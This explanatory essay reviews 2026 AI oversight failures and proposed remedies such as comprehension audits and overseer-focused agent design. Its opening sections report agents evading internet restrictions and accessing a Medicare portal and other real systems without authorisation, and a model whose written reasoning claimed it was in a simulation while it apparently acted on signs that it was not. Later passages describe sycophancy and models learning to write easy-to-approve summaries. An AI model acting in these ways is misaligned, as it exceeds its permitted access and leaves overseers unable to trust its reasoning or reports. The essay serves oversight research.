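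OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters reported in August that the company had also paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, where it did not meet strengthened controls. Despite these measures, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

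The Associated Press linked the September pause instead to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. An agent accessed a Medicare portal in June, but the access was not discovered until August, and notification followed in September. The act was sudden and dramatic, but it was also a low-visibility error because it went unnoticed for about two months.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April. Hugging Face had disclosed a breach two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and that breach may well have prompted the search that found Anthropic's incidents, but the search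 could also have already been under way.

In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was in a simulation. But the company found clear signs in the test environment that the internet connection was real, and the model's actions were consistent with it having noticed them. An overseer who trusted the written reasoning could have concluded that the model was merely confused. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

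The table compares the incidents by delay, detection and response.

| Failure | Delay | Who noticed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | About 3 days from release | Some testers beforehand, then users and OpenAI | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a release |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | About 3 weeks to an investigation | Users | More sensitive tests, run on live systems |
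| Graders seeing reasoning at Anthropic | Unnoticed in two earlier models | Anthropic | New controls planned |
| Filters off on contractor platforms | 11 months | Anthropic | Filters restored; earlier risk rating corrected |
| Hugging Face breach | About a week to trace the source | Hugging Face | Training pauses and stronger controls |

Only the breaches led a company to stop training. They also harmed or endangered other organisations, so their severity may explain the stronger response as much as their visibility does. A pause counts as a redesign of oversight only if the company changes how people supervise the systems before restarting them. In September both companies committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which could be a more lasting change.

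OpenAI changed its release rules within a week of the sycophantic update, though the failure was much less dramatic than a break-in. Users could see the fault in their own conversations and complain about it publicly. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen what its graders were reading. In these few cases, whether outsiders could see the failure seems to explain the speed of the response better than how suddenly the failure began.

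### Who reads the code that AI writes

Many of these companies' safeguards are software, and AI models now write most of that software. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites this figure, along with Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. The figure doesn't measure how carefully people read the code.

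Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that pull requests had risen to 2.09 times their baseline, while the rates at which developers merged them and later reverted (undid) them stayed flat. If reviewers' total time did not change, each request would get about 48 percent of the attention it used to. The flat rates do not necessarily mean that any drop in attention was harmless.

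A merge rate hardly depends on what reviewers find, so it can't show how many defects they miss. When a reviewer spots a defect, the author usually corrects it and the request is still merged. Suppose 1,000 requests contain 50 subtle defects. If careful reviewers find 30 and the authors fix them, 20 get through. If hurried reviewers find only 10, 40 get through, but the merge rate can stay the same. With 2.09 times as many requests, hurried reviewers would let about 84 through.

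A revert rate counts only defects that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. A defect that crashes the product on its first day will probably be counted. One that lets a grader read a model's reasoning may go unnoticed for months, and a developer who finds it may write a correction instead of reverting. Developers also need to understand the code well enough to find what went wrong, so weaker understanding could keep the revert rate low. A flat rate is equally consistent with review that stayed good. To tell the difference, a company could have experts review a random sample of merged requests again or plant defects in the review queue.

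Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of reviewers' attention in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. People reviewed about 80 percent of requests to change code that had no detectable use of AI in both periods. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of the early 2024 rate for these requests, and to 36 percent for requests that showed signs of AI use. For the accounts that submitted the most requests, often with automated tools, the share reviewed by a person fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

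The fall in comments sounds worse than it may be. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers wrote 46 percent as many comments per line, the total number of comments would have changed by a factor of roughly:

2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

This is a crude estimate, since it multiplies a median for one group by an average for another. It suggests that reviewers may have been writing more comments than before, but spread over far more code. AI-written code may also be wordier, or contain fewer of the small slips that reviewers like to point out. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right.

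In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work and leaving people less familiar with it, or narrow it, because machines keep detailed logs and can free researchers to spend more time checking. They suggest tracing defects back to the reviews they passed and recording how long they took to surface. This would give direct evidence about slow errors, but they rank it as the oversight measure that takes the most effort, and it leaves out defects nobody has found yet.

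### Testing whether researchers understand their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining people as well as code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the researchers responsible. They then call the researchers to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The researchers must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

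At least one person on the team must be able to answer on each important point. The team must understand the design, code and process deeply, but needs only good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must stop development and hold back any release that depends on the work until someone has the missing knowledge. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything.

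A company could not examine everything this way, so the audits rely on sampling. If a team would fail on a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

If it would fail on only 5 percent, the same 17 audits have a 58 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and raising that chance to 99 percent takes 90 audits. The method is therefore suited to detecting a broad loss of understanding, but it would be a poor way to find a single dangerous component that nobody understands, unless other evidence led the auditors to it.

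Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. A large AI company could easily pay for this. But few people outside these companies have the expertise to be auditors, and those who do may depend on the companies for income or access. A company racing its competitors might also weaken the standard whenever an audit threatened a release.

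The pilot's result would also be ambiguous if the auditors found no gaps. The researchers might understand their work well, or the audit might be bad at exposing ignorance, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot couldn't show which. Testing the auditors on a team that had deliberately been given an incomplete account of its own project could help.

Even a reliable audit would measure understanding, which is only part of catching errors. A researcher can explain why graders should not see a model's reasoning without knowing that one of them does. The audit would expose this error only if the auditors chose the right training task and asked exactly what the grader received. If Redwood's guess about divided responsibility is correct, every team might have passed an audit of its own work even if nobody had checked the whole process.

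### Agents designed for the people who supervise them

Developers can also change what the overseer sees and does during ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat an overseer's needs as seriously as an agent's abilities. An agent could ask people to record their own view before it shows its recommendation. The raters in Shi and colleagues' experiments never had to do this. Before a risky step, the agent could ask the overseer what assumption the approval depends on. It could also group related actions so that a person reviews one complete piece of work instead of approving fifty fragments.

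Organisations that use agents could also rotate people between assisted and unassisted tasks, enforce breaks, and make sure that the person approving the work doesn't benefit from its approval. They could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. The flat merge rate reported by He and colleagues would be much more informative next to a record of how long reviewers spent on each request. A reviewer who missed planted errors would get a break, a different task or retraining.

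Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could feed back into training. They describe a possible case in which tired people approve confident summaries without reading them, a developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work, and the next model learns to write summaries that are even easier to approve. The GPT-4o update shows that at least part of this mechanism is realistic, since OpenAI thinks users' ratings helped make the model too agreeable.

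These designs take extra time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. If a company adds a question to every approval, its staff may learn to click through the questions, so it would have to reserve them for decisions that matter. Timing people's reviews is also a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the figures to judge performance, reviewers can inflate them by leaving requests open without reading them.

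Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learned to judge search results won't necessarily adapt to agents in the same way, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The first point is convincing, but the second is a forecast, and practice with feedback did seem to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

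Some of the individual designs come from experiments with other kinds of automation, and a few are new ideas that Mitchell and colleagues have not tested. The researchers recommend using several designs together, although no trial has shown that the combination helps people catch an agent's errors over months of real work. A company could run such a trial by giving half of its reviewers the new design, planting the same errors in both groups' work, and comparing what each group catches in the first week and after six months.
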